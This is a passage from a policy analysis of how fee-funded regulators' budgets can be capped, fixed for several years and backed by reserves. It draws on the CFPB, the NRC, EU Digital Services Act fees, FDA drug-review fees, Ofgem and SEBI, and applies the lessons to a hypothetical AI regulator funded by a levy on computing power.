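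Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) still defends the profit reading, arguing that her interpretation creates a serious problem under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. The question may stop mattering in practice if the Federal Reserve is making a profit again, as the plaintiffs told Jackson. She assumed that it was still losing money and did not decide the point.

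For now, the courts require the CFPB to keep requesting money, subject to the lower cap. *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) describes a June bill that would restore the old level and lock it in. In July, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*, Vought asked a House panel to restrict the CFPB's funding further. If the profit reading had prevailed, the CFPB's income would have depended on interest rates, which are even less related to its workload than the size of the lending industry is. A designer who fixes a sum therefore has to specify where the money will come from and what happens if that source runs out.

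### A ceiling per reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's reactors. Congress sets its budget, and the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to recover about 100% of that budget from the industry, apart from certain excluded activities. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (NRC, 2026) shows the calculation. From a budget of $971.5 million, the NRC subtracts $152.6 million for the excluded activities, which taxpayers fund. After small billing adjustments, it has to collect $818.8 million. It expects $188.2 million of this from hourly charges for specific work such as reviewing applications, and the rest has to come from annual fees, including $527.6 million from operating reactors.

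$527.6 million ÷ 95 reactors = $5.554 million per reactor

This is a budget-first levy, so each reactor's fee depends on how many others are open. The number of reactors rose from 94 to 95 because the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status. Without Palisades, every other reactor would have owed about $59,000 more. If ten reactors closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, the fee would rise by 12%, to $6.2 million.

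The NRC's costs would probably fall somewhat after ten closures, because it would have fewer plants to inspect. But it would still need its headquarters, its computer systems and much of its research. The hourly rate in the same rule shows the effect of such fixed costs. The rate rose from $318 to $337 even though the costs it recovers fell by 3.3%, because the staff hours over which the NRC spreads those costs fell by 8.7%.

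Annual fees also have to make up for any drop in hourly charges. In 2026 the budget for operating reactors rose by $13.5 million, while the hourly charges the NRC expected from them fell by $15.5 million, partly because it had become quicker at renewing licences. Quicker renewals therefore helped raise the annual fee by 4.4% despite the extra reactor, although those applying for renewals paid less for the review.

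Congress passed the 2019 Act while the number of operating reactors in the country was falling, from 104 in 2012 to 92 a decade later. The Act caps the annual fee for a reactor, as far as practicable, at the 2015 fee adjusted for consumer prices. The 2015 fee was around $5 million and prices have risen by more than a third since, so the cap should now be at least $6.5 million, well above the current fee. At $6.5 million and with today's costs, the cap would start to limit fees if the number of reactors fell to 81.

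Below that number of reactors, the NRC could not recover its whole budget and stay within the ceiling. Each further closure would reduce its reactor fees by $6.5 million, and it could not pass the loss on to the remaining reactors. The budget-first levy would then behave like an open levy on the number of reactors, with an elasticity of 1. The Treasury would bear the shortfall first, because the NRC, like the SEC, spends an appropriation. A regulator funded only by fees would bear it directly.

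Without a cap, each closure could raise the remaining plants' fees and drive more of them out of business. This effect is probably weak for reactors. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so the fee is less than 2% of its revenue. The effect would be stronger in an industry with only a few payers.

The 2026 rule also introduces fixed caps on what the NRC charges for individual licensing reviews, as an executive order of May 2025 directed. The NRC expects the caps to make costs predictable and its own work more efficient. But capping the fee for a review does not limit the work the review requires. Under the version the NRC proposed in March, neither applicants nor licensees would pay for work beyond the cap unless the applicant was at fault. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports fee reform,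 objected that no statute provided money for that work. Without such money, reviewers who reach the cap have a reason to stop pursuing safety questions that are still open.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges small licensees less than their share of the cost. Taxpayers cover the $10.4 million it does not recover from them, because that amount is excluded from what fees must fund. Whoever caps a fee can likewise decide in advance who will pay the rest.

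### A percentage of each platform's profit

The European Union's Digital Services Act caps each firm's fee and charges the unpaid remainder to the other firms. Under the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and they pay for that supervision. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), the Commission estimates each year what supervision will cost in the following year. It divides that total among the services according to their numbers of users and the part of the year for which the rules covered them. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit in the previous financial year. The Commission charges any amount left unpaid because of this cap to the providers that have not reached their own limits, and repeats this step until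 it has allocated the whole sum.

Suppose that supervision costs €60 million and that three platforms have equal numbers of users.

| Platform | Worldwide profit | Maximum fee | Share by users | Final fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100bn | €50m | €20m | €34m |
| B | €50bn | €25m | €20m | €25m |
| C | €2bn | €1m | €20m | €1m |

Platform C pays €1 million, leaving €19 million of its share unpaid. Adding half of that to B's fee would raise it to €29.5 million, so B pays its cap of €25 million and A pays the rest. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry association, objected to this redistribution while the rules were still in draft, because it could leave a firm with a fee out of proportion to its number of users. In this example, A does pay 70% more than its share, but the redistribution keeps the Commission's budget independent of the profits of B and C. Without it, the Commission would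 have collected only €41 million, and even less if C's profits had fallen.

This works only while the providers' combined profits are large enough. The Commission expects supervision to cost €58.5 million in 2027, and raising that much at 0.05% requires combined profits of at least €117 billion. The largest technology companies earn far more than that, so at present the percentage cap affects only how the providers divide the bill. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024. Its profit the year before was about $39 billion, which puts its maximum near $20 million. If the same percentage determined the total instead of limiting each share, the Commission's budget would rise and fall with the providers' profits.

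Profit is also a poor measure of how much supervision a firm needs. A provider that makes a loss pays no fee, however many users it has. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If the group that owns ChatGPT reports a loss, it will pay nothing, and profitable platforms will pay for supervising ChatGPT. A cap based on revenue would avoid this, but young firms with sales and no profits would then have to pay.

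The amounts charged so far have followed the Commission's estimates. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 (Kroet, 2025) and €54.8 million in 2025, and it plans to charge €42.9 million for 2026. The drop comes from an earlier estimate that was too high. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that supervision in 2025 cost €42.6 million, 27% less than expected, partly because the Commission hired staff later than planned. It has to subtract the €15.7 million surplus from the next bill. Comparing estimated and actual costs each year is a useful check, because the Commission makes the estimates itself and payers wait about two years for a correction.

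### The lawsuits over counting users

Because fees depend on the number of users, someone has to count each platform's users. For 2023, the Commission used one method for every platform, with data from outside firms, and attached the method to each platform's fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued, and on September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

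The court annulled the decisions because the Commission had set the counting method in the wrong kind of legal act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The method is an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can block. The court found no error in the obligation to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly.

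The Commission could have written the method into its 2023 regulation, one of the remedies that the European Audiovisual Observatory describes, but it appealed instead. It filed its appeal in the Meta case on November 20, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*), and has also appealed in the TikTok case. While the appeals continue, the judgments are not final and the 12 months do not begin. The Commission's June estimate, *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount* (2026), still relies on the 2023 regulation.

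By March 2026, eleven cases over the fees were pending, including challenges by Google, Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando. Every provider had paid its 2025 fee on time, so the litigation had not interrupted the Commission's income, but it might have been avoidable. A regulator that chooses how to measure the fee base can shift costs from one firm to another. To prevent this, a legislature has to approve the method of measurement as well as the percentage.

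### Indexing, changing and exceeding the cap

A fixed sum needs an index, or inflation will reduce its real value. Pay is the obvious index because regulators spend most of their money on staff. Staff account for 69% of the Commission's estimate for 2027. If pay rises one percentage point a year faster than prices, a cap that follows consumer prices, like the NRC's ceiling, will pay for about 9% fewer staff after ten years. The CFPB's cap follows public-sector pay, so it avoids most of this loss.

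Public-sector pay can also be the wrong index if the regulator must compete with industry for specialists, as an AI regulator would for engineers. Indexing the cap to salaries in the regulated industry would let the regulator keep hiring them. But those salaries rise in a boom, so officials would again gain spending power when the industry did well. An index of pay for technical work across the economy would weaken that link, although an industry that employs many technical workers would still affect the index.

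A regulator should not be able to change its own cap. The EU wrote the 0.05% limit into the Digital Services Act, so the Commission can estimate its costs but cannot raise the limit alone. Congress holds the same power over the CFPB's cap, and the 2025 cut shows the risk of letting a legislature change a cap easily. Requiring a larger majority, or delaying changes by a year or two, would make it harder to punish a regulator for a particular decision, but also harder to correct a mistake in the original cap.

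Even a good index doesn't account for growth in the regulator's workload. If a regulator's costs start at $100 million and grow by 10% a year, while its $110 million cap grows by 2.5%, costs will exceed the cap in the second year. After five years, costs will be $161 million and the cap $124 million. The regulator then has to inspect less often or leave some duties undone, and it has a reason to drop the most expensive investigations, which often involve the largest firms.

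Lawmakers can plan in advance for a cap that turns out to be too tight. For the CFPB's first years, Dodd-Frank authorised up to $200 million a year in additional appropriations if the cap proved too low, but Congress would still have had to approve the money. Such approval can come too late, as it did for the SEC after Enron. The fees that US drug makers pay for reviews of new medicines adjust automatically for workload, which is faster but relies on a sound measure of the work.

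The 2019 nuclear law has another kind of exception, which lets the NRC waive the ceiling on reactor fees for one year if it tells the responsible committees of Congress in writing that the ceiling may compromise its safety and security mission. The NRC can act before Congress votes and has to justify each waiver in terms of safety, but it makes that judgment itself. A stricter version could let the regulator raise the money immediately, require an outside auditor to confirm the need within a few months, and refund the firms if the auditor disagrees.

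## Fixing the budget for several years

A multi-year settlement fixes in advance what a regulator may spend in each of several years. Officials still recalculate the fee rate every year to raise the agreed sum, so growth in the industry lowers the rate and leaves the budget unchanged from the plan. Legislators who dislike one of the regulator's decisions cannot cut its budget in response until the settlement ends, unless they pass a new law.

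Fixing the rate for five years instead would make it easier for firms to plan, but it would only create a five-year open levy.

The protection also weakens as the budget settlement nears its end. A regulator that bans a profitable product in the first year of a five-year settlement has about four years to show that the ban was right before anyone revisits its budget, while one that does so in the fifth year may be negotiating its next budget in the same month.

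### Most regulators have one-year budgets

In January 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 57 regulators of energy, communications, transport and water in 31 countries. Its report *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators* says that 90% had their budgets decided every year and that the rest, about six regulators, had budgets of at least three years. The OECD calls the yearly talks "pinch-points" because they expose regulators to undue influence more often. A larger survey in 2023 covered 149 regulators in 42 countries, but the summary of *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* (Van Langen, Prieto La Noire and colleagues, 2025) gives no new figure for the length of budgets.

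If a ministry can rewrite a five-year plan every year, the regulator has a one-year budget and a forecast for the other four. Peru's finance ministry approves three-year budget programmes for the country's regulators, but only the first year is final, and the later figures may change with the economy or the government's priorities. In more than a quarter of the cases the OECD surveyed, the budget authority could change an approved budget without oversight by the legislature.

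### How the drug-review budget works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines can be sold, has charged drug makers fees under five-year agreements since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. The think tank American Action Forum describes the original deal, made when review backlogs were long, as fees in exchange for meeting performance goals. Congress has renewed the Act six times, most recently as PDUFA VII, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027.

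Each version sets the fee revenue for the first year and a formula for later years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) applies the formula, starting from a base amount, a sum of money unrelated to the fee base.

| Item, fiscal year 2026 | Amount | Stays in next year's base amount? |
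|---|---|---|
| Base amount | $1,434.4m | Yes |
| Inflation (5.03%) | $72.2m | Yes |
| Hiring and retention | $4.0m | Yes |
| Workload | $0 | Yes |
| New posts promised in PDUFA VII | $4.9m | Yes |
| Operating reserve | $0 | No |
| Direct costs of new projects | $40.6m | No |
| **Total** | **$1,556.0m** | |

The FDA raises 20% of the total from applications and 80% from yearly fees on approved products. For 2026 it expected the equivalent of 66.469 full-fee applications, the average of the previous ten years, and 2,815 product fees:

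application fee = $311.2 million ÷ 66.469 = $4.68 million

product fee = $1,244.8 million ÷ 2,815 = $442,213

Under this budget-first levy, more products or applications mean lower fees for each. A company pays the application fee when it submits the application, whatever the FDA later decides. If the FDA rejects the drug, it forgoes a product fee worth 0.03% of the total. That loss lasts only until the FDA next calculates the rate and spreads the same budget over the other products. An official therefore has almost no financial reason to approve a particular drug.

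Fee income can still differ from the plan within a year. In 2024 application fees brought in 25% less than expected, but product fees brought in 6% more, and total collections came within 0.2% of the target. The FDA may keep any excess, which would give it a small stake in the industry's growth if there were no operating reserve adjustment. This adjustment raises fees when the money the FDA carries forward would cover less than 10 weeks of operations and lowers them when it would cover more than 14. For 2026 the FDA estimated its reserve at 10.28 weeks, so it made no change.

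### How industry growth gets back into the budget

The base amount rose 32% between fiscal years 2023 and 2027, from $1.152 billion to $1.515 billion. Based on the yearly figures in the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*, inflation accounted for $196 million of the $364 million increase, the posts promised in the 2022 agreement for $110 million, workload for $37 million, and hiring and retention for $21 million.

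The workload adjustment is the most direct way for industry growth to affect the budget. The FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings, manufacturing changes and other items it will handle, then uses staff time records to estimate how many posts that work requires. It converts the posts into dollars only after managers check whether the agency could use more people. For 2026 the FDA's main drug centre forecast 127 new applications, up from 115 in 2024, and 10,758 active files on experimental drugs, up from 10,015. The agency still set the adjustment at zero because it expected planned fees to cover any extra staff.

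Budget growth through this adjustment at least comes with more work. But the adjustment responds to sustained increases in submissions, and each addition stays in the base amount, so a boom that fades after three years can raise the budget permanently. The FDA also makes the forecast itself, and the managers' check, though useful, is internal.

A less obvious weakness of the inflation adjustment is that most of it depends on the average rise in what the FDA pays its own staff, which was 5.4% a year from 2022 to 2024. If the agency has to raise salaries because drug companies are hiring its scientists, later fees rise too. Government pay rules limit this effect, but with an index based on the regulator's own costs, past spending increases can still raise later budgets.

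Most of the growth in collections has come at renewals. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, collections were $329 million in the first five-year period and $5.26 billion in the sixth, from 2018 to 2022. They roughly doubled at each of the first three renewals, before adjusting for inflation. The FDA also took on more work over those years, so the increase does not only reflect industry growth. But even if the budget barely responds to industry growth during a five-year period, the next negotiation can still take that growth into account.

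### Keeping public money in the budget

Congress wanted drug fees to add to the FDA's public funding, not replace it. Each year, the FDA may collect and spend the fees only if three conditions hold. Its general appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least as large as in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The agency must also spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, again adjusted for inflation. Finally, the year's appropriation act must specify the fees.

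In 2025 the condition required $288 million in public spending on drug review, and actual public spending was $399 million. Fees paid for another $1.36 billion, or 77% of the total. The condition sets a minimum amount of public money but not a minimum share of the total. Across the whole FDA, appropriations grew by about 2% between 2021 and 2026, while user fee revenue grew by more than 30% (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

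The conditions also return to legislators some of the yearly power that a long settlement takes away. If public spending on drug review fell below $288 million, the FDA would lose access to nearly five times that amount in fees. Although Pink Sheet's *US FDA's FY 2027 Budget Proposes Non-User Fee Funding Cuts* describes proposed reductions for 2027, a breach looks unlikely for now. On 2025 figures, Congress would have to cut the general appropriation by more than half to breach the first condition. A designer who wants the same safeguard could reduce fees in proportion to any shortfall in public funding instead of stopping them altogether.

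### Negotiating with the firms that pay

Every five years the FDA and the drug industry negotiate the industry's fees and a "commitment letter" that lists the agency's goals, including how quickly it should review applications. Congress then receives the fee provisions and the goals together. The Congressional Record (2022) printed the last such package two days before the old fee authority expired, when rejecting it would have put most of the drug-review budget at risk.

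The industry has much more access to these talks than anyone else outside the agency. The log in the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and January 8, 2026, and three with patient groups and other stakeholders up to January 9. The trade association BIO (2026) calls itself "a lead industry negotiator" of the agreement. In one finance session, the FDA answered industry questions about its pending hires and internal controls. Al-Faruque (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, reports that the industry also bargained over the formula, seeking a reserve of 9 to 11 weeks, while the FDA would go no lower than 10 to 12.

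At a meeting that the FDA (2026) held in April, consumer and patient groups worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety. Some also objected that the agreement had no measures of public health outcomes, and that independent researchers could not attend meetings between the FDA and industry about products already on sale. Drug companies gain a great deal from a faster FDA, though not from a larger one in itself, and a renewal lets them trade fees for speed.

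Defenders reply that patients also gain from speed. In 1992, reviews took more than 29 months on average, and 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval now takes 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs, and about 70% of new medicines are approved first in the United States. The goals also set deadlines for the FDA's decisions without requiring it to approve a drug.

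### What the deadlines did to decisions

A deadline can still lead reviewers who run short of time to approve a drug they would otherwise have questioned further. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The first group had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. Because few drugs are ever withdrawn, the estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to nearly 28 times.

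FDA staff disputed the data and found no significant difference using their own figures. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and colleagues, again found that approvals bunched just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems once on sale. Drugs with difficult evidence may take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the bunching shows that deadlines changed at least the timing of decisions.

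In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under PDUFA saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. The harm estimate leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with serious side effects, but the margin is wide enough that the Act probably did more good than harm.

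The Act's benefits do not require the payers to negotiate the deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues (2003) linked faster reviews mainly to the number of FDA staff and less to the source of the money. A legislature could fix a five-year budget large enough to hire those staff and set the review goals itself, after hearing from companies and patients on equal terms.

### The renewal due in 2027

The current fee authority expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA (2026) told stakeholders on May 20, 2026, that it had finished negotiating with industry, and it published the proposed commitment letter in August. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the goals for review times stay the same. Public comment closed in October, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027.

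Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, describes the agreement as the first in thirty years to get shorter and cheaper, with less new hiring. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) puts the net cut to the base amount at $48.3 million, about 3% of the current figure. The proposal would end the separate additions for hiring and new posts, limit the workload adjustment and lower the maximum reserve. It would also halve the application fee for some drugs with early trials in the United States, and other payers would make up the difference. The government is therefore starting to use the fee schedule for industrial policy.

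The proposal also adds a way to revise the budget midway. An outside contractor would assess the drug-review programme by March 2029, and the FDA would then decide whether any efficiencies the contractor found should change the revenue for 2030 to 2032. The outside check is only partial because the FDA would choose the contractor and make the final decision.

The fee companies pay per application fell by 1.7% for 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Congress has not yet passed the user fee renewal, but a senior FDA official says the midterm elections are unlikely to affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

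### Ofgem's limit on itself

Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, tried a much simpler settlement. For years it had limited what energy networks could charge with a formula known as RPI−X, which let prices rise by inflation (the retail price index) minus a set percentage. From 2005 it applied the same formula to its own spending for five years, with X at 3%:

next year's limit = this year's limit × (1 + inflation − 3%)

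With inflation at 3%, an Ofgem budget of £40 million would stay at £40 million and lose about 14% of its purchasing power over five years. The formula did not include energy sales, so Ofgem could not gain from higher sales or prices. The companies that paid its costs could expect a smaller bill in real terms without having to negotiate any goals in return.

The formula assumes that a regulator can do the same job for slightly less money each year. But governments gave Ofgem environmental schemes to run, and a 2018 law required it to cap household energy prices. These new duties needed more money, which a formula that only subtracts cannot provide. A self-imposed limit also gives a regulator little protection from its government, and Ofgem's spending now depends on limits agreed with the Treasury. In 2013, Ofgem replaced RPI−X for the networks with longer controls based more on what companies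 deliver.

### An industry that grows 100-fold within one settlement

Prices and workload usually drift apart slowly enough for a five-year budget to cope. AI may be different. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for five years, the fee base would be nearly 100 times as large:

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 98

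Suppose an AI regulator starts with a budget of $100 million and charges a fee on computing power. Prices rise by 2.5% a year, and its work, measured in evaluations and inspections, grows by 20% a year (an illustrative figure). In the last row of the table, an outside reviewer resets the budget to match the work after three years, and the budget then rises with prices.

| Rule for the budget | At the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
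|---|---|---|---|
| Open levy on computing power | $100m | $1,563m | $9,766m |
| Indexed to prices | $100m | $108m | $113m |
| Indexed to counted tasks and prices | $100m | $186m | $282m |
| Indexed to prices, reviewed after 3 years | $100m | $186m | $196m |

An open levy would give the regulator almost $10 billion for work that costs $282 million. Tying the budget to a price index would completely separate it from industry growth, but after five years the budget would pay for only 40% of the work. Under that index, the fee per unit of computing power would fall by about 99%.

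Counting tasks matches the budget to the workload most closely if the regulator cannot create the tasks itself. Inspections are a poor choice because an agency can order more of them to raise its budget. The FDA's workload formula relies mostly on what companies submit, which is harder for the agency to inflate. An AI regulator could count the new models that developers report or the serious incidents at their sites, and an outside body could set the hours allowed for each.

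Even a budget based on a good count of the regulator's work can grow with the industry. If the law requires an evaluation of every model trained above a fixed amount of computing power, more models will cross that threshold each year as chips get cheaper, whether or not the models are dangerous. The regulator would then gain posts as the industry grew and lose them if it slowed that growth. Raising the threshold as the technology improves would weaken this effect, as would capping how much the count can change the budget in one year, although a cap would also delay money for necessary work.

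An outside reviewer can respond to changes that an index would miss, such as a new kind of model that takes ten times as long to test. But a review also creates another opportunity to put pressure on the regulator in the middle of the settlement. If anyone can ask for a review at any time, the regulator in effect has an annual budget again, and a firm that lost a case could ask for a review in retaliation.

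The rule for reopening the settlement therefore needs a measurable trigger, such as a new legal duty or a workload more than 25% above or below the forecast. In the example, a plan that assumed no growth in work would reach that trigger in the second year. Neither the regulator nor the payers should appoint the reviewer, who should examine only the amount of work and its cost, not whether the regulator's decisions were right. Allowing only one review per settlement would keep most of the protection. If the industry is changing too fast for that, a three-year settlement is probably safer than a five-year one reopened every year.

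## Setting up a reserve and disposing of surpluses

A budget-first levy fixes what a regulator may spend, but the fees it collects still depend on how accurate the forecast of the fee base was. The SEC can leave any shortfall to the Treasury because it spends an appropriation. A regulator funded only by fees has to cover a shortfall itself, so it needs a reserve fund and a rule for disposing of surpluses.

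Suppose such a regulator has a budget of $100 million. If the fee base falls 10% short of the forecast, it loses $10 million. If a firm that pays 15% of the fees leaves halfway through the year, it loses another $7.5 million before officials can recalculate the rate. A crisis that raises its workload by half for six months costs $25 million more. Together these come to $42.5 million, or about 22 weeks of spending. Adding them up is prudent because a slump in the industry could cause all three at once.

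### Why a reserve needs a ceiling

A budget-first levy removes the regulator's stake in industry growth, but forecasting errors restore it if the regulator may keep everything it over-collects. Forecasts for a fast-growing industry can easily be too low year after year. An AI regulator with a $100 million budget might set its rate on the assumption that computing power will double. If computing power grew 2.5-fold instead, the regulator would collect $125 million. After four such years it would have an extra $100 million, equal to a full year's budget. Its officials would know that slower growth would end the surpluses, and they would also have a reason to forecast low.

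Once the reserve reaches its ceiling, further industry growth adds nothing to it. Until then, each extra dollar still benefits the regulator, so the ceiling should not be far above the amount the regulator needs. The ceiling should be a fixed sum or a number of weeks of the approved budget, because a ceiling defined as a share of fees collected would rise with the industry.

### Five rules to write

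The law that creates a reserve has to specify its target size, its ceiling, the source of its money, who may draw on it and for what, and where any excess goes.

US law sets a target for the fund of the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which compensates customers of failed brokers. GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires brokers to pay at least 0.5% of their gross revenue from securities business until the fund reaches $150 million, and again whenever it falls below $100 million, unless the SEC chooses other amounts. The fund therefore refills faster when brokers earn more. A regulator can avoid this by adding a fixed sum to its fee total. To build a $20 million reserve over four years, the regulator in the example would set its rate to raise $105 million a year instead of $100 million.

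A ceiling on reserves can also be too low. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to limit the unspent money of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to 5% of a reduced funding cap and send the rest to the Treasury. The limit would have been $12 million, less than three weeks of spending at the cap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Provisions Related to CFPB Funding*. The final law left the limit out.

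The same bill would have taken $428 million from a separate fund where the CFPB keeps penalties, nearly as much as the agency may now draw in a year. Penalties are a poor source of money for a reserve because a regulator that could add them to its own reserve would have a financial reason to impose fines.

A regulator should be able to draw on the reserve automatically to cover a shortfall in fees, since the budget has already authorised the spending. Extra spending in a crisis needs approval from outside the agency, or at least a prompt report. The reserve should pay only for temporary costs. If it pays for permanent posts, the next budget has to take them over, and a single year of high collections permanently raises the budget.

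### Three surplus rules over the same two years

The regulator may keep a surplus, carry it forward to reduce the next year's fees, or remit it to the government. Suppose it forecasts a fee base of $50 billion in each of two years and needs $100 million a year, so it initially sets a fee rate of 0.2%. The base is actually $55 billion in the first year and $45 billion in the second. The last two rows of the table show how the money the regulator can spend would change if the forecast errors were larger.

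| | Keep | Carry forward | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees collected in year 1 | $110m | $110m | $110m |
| Fee target for year 2 | $100m | $90m | $100m |
| Fees collected in year 2 | $90m | $81m | $90m |
| Spendable over both years | $200m | $200m, including $9m from the reserve | $190m |
| Fee target for year 3 | $100m | $109m | $100m |
| Effect of a year 1 base $5bn larger | +$10m | none | none |
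| Effect of a year 2 base $5bn smaller | −$10m | none | −$10m |

Only carrying the balance forward leaves the regulator indifferent to whether the industry grows or shrinks. A regulator that must remit its surplus to the government gains nothing from a good year but bears the loss in a bad one, so its officials still have a reason to avoid any decision that would shrink the industry. A remittance rule removes this reason only if the government also covers shortfalls.

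Carrying a deficit forward means that firms have to make it up when they can least afford to. If the base stays at $45 billion, raising $109 million in the third year requires a rate of 0.24%, a fifth higher than the original. Spreading the $9 million over three years would lower the rate to about 0.23%, but the reserve would take longer to refill.

Large surpluses also cause fee rates to swing. If the SEC had carried forward its excess of about $1.5 billion from fiscal year 2025, it would have needed only about $650 million from sellers of shares in 2026. Its rate would have been around $6 per million dollars of sales instead of $20.60.

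A refund is fairer than a credit when the payers change from year to year, because the money goes back to the firms that overpaid, including any that have since left. In earlier appropriation acts, Congress required the SEC to refund unused office lease money that came from fees, dividing it among the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body in proportion to what each had paid. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), the SEC asked Congress to let it use leftover lease money at any of its offices, despite those requirements.

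The four designs below differ mainly in where they send a surplus.

| Design | Where the extra money goes | Limit on the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Reserve Fund, 2011–2025 | US Treasury | $50m in deposits a year and a balance of $100m |
| Securities and Exchange Board of India, 2019 rule | 25% to a reserve, the rest to the government | Two years' spending |
| New Zealand's memorandum accounts | Later years' fees | No general figure, but sometimes a limit on recovering old deficits |
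| European Central Bank, fees for 2019 | Next year's fees | No separate reserve |

### A capped reserve that Congress abolished

The SEC no longer has the small reserve fund that Congress gave it in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. Under US Congress' *Securities and Exchange Commission Match Funding*, the fund was financed by the fees that companies pay to register securities, not by the fee on share trading. The SEC could commit up to $100 million a year from the fund without an appropriation, for anything it considered necessary to its functions. It had to tell Congress the date, amount and purpose of each commitment within 10 days.

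The limit on deposits made the fund almost completely independent of the market. The Act set a target for registration fees of $425 million in 2012, rising to $705 million in 2020. Each year, $50 million of the fees went to the fund and the rest went to the Treasury. Collections would have had to fall 93% below the 2020 target before the SEC's deposit shrank.

The fund was too small to protect the SEC from a serious shortfall, since $100 million covers less than two and a half weeks of its current budget. The SEC spent the money mostly on technology, including its database of company filings, its system for handling tips and complaints, and tools for analysing high-frequency trading. Bloomberg Law's *Dodd-Frank Overhaul Could Eliminate SEC’s Reserve Fund Spending* (2016) recounts that Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, told a House committee in 2010 that the fund would let the agency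 finance long projects "with certainty in case of budget adjustments". Large computer systems take several years to build, so a project that depends on annual appropriations can lose its funding partway through.

Republicans in Congress attacked the SEC's reserve fund for a decade. The House Appropriations Committee tried to abolish it in 2015 and settled for a $25 million cut. President Trump asked Congress to eliminate it three years in a row, according to Law360's *Trump Again Targets SEC's $50M Reserve Fund For Cuts*. Huizenga's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 118–48* (2024) proposed stopping deposits for two years.

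Congress abolished the fund in July 2025, in the same law that cut the CFPB's cap. The fund probably held $56 million or less at the time, judging by the September 2024 figure in the Congressional Research Service's *P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law, Title III* (2025), but the Congressional Budget Office expected the repeal to save $448 million over ten years. The text in the Senate Banking Committee's *Title III—Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* let the SEC keep paying for current projects until October 1, 2025. On that date the remaining money went to the Treasury, including money the SEC had already committed.

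### India's transfer to the government

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) had built up a much larger reserve. The Wire put it at about 38 billion rupees (roughly $550 million at the time) in March 2019, up 3 billion rupees from a year earlier. That July the government proposed to take most of any future surplus. Under the amended law, which Tax Management India reproduces, SEBI puts 25% of each year's surplus into a reserve fund capped at SEBI's total spending in the previous two years. The rest goes to the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account.

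Ajay Tyagi, SEBI's chairman, asked the finance ministry on July 10 to review the plan. According to The Wire, he thought it would harm SEBI's work and the securities market. He also thought the government should have waited for a council of financial regulators already discussing the matter. People close to SEBI objected that market firms pay fees for SEBI's services, so sending the money to the government would turn part of each fee into a tax. The lower house of parliament passed the provision later that month, The Hindu reported.

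The reserve grew by 3 billion rupees in that last year. If all of that had been surplus, SEBI would have kept 750 million and the government would have received 2.25 billion. The rule therefore cuts SEBI's share of each extra rupee of surplus to a quarter and gives the rest to the government. Choudhary wrote in December 2019 that the government wanted the money to reduce its deficit and had asked SEBI for a status report, while the stand-off between them continued.

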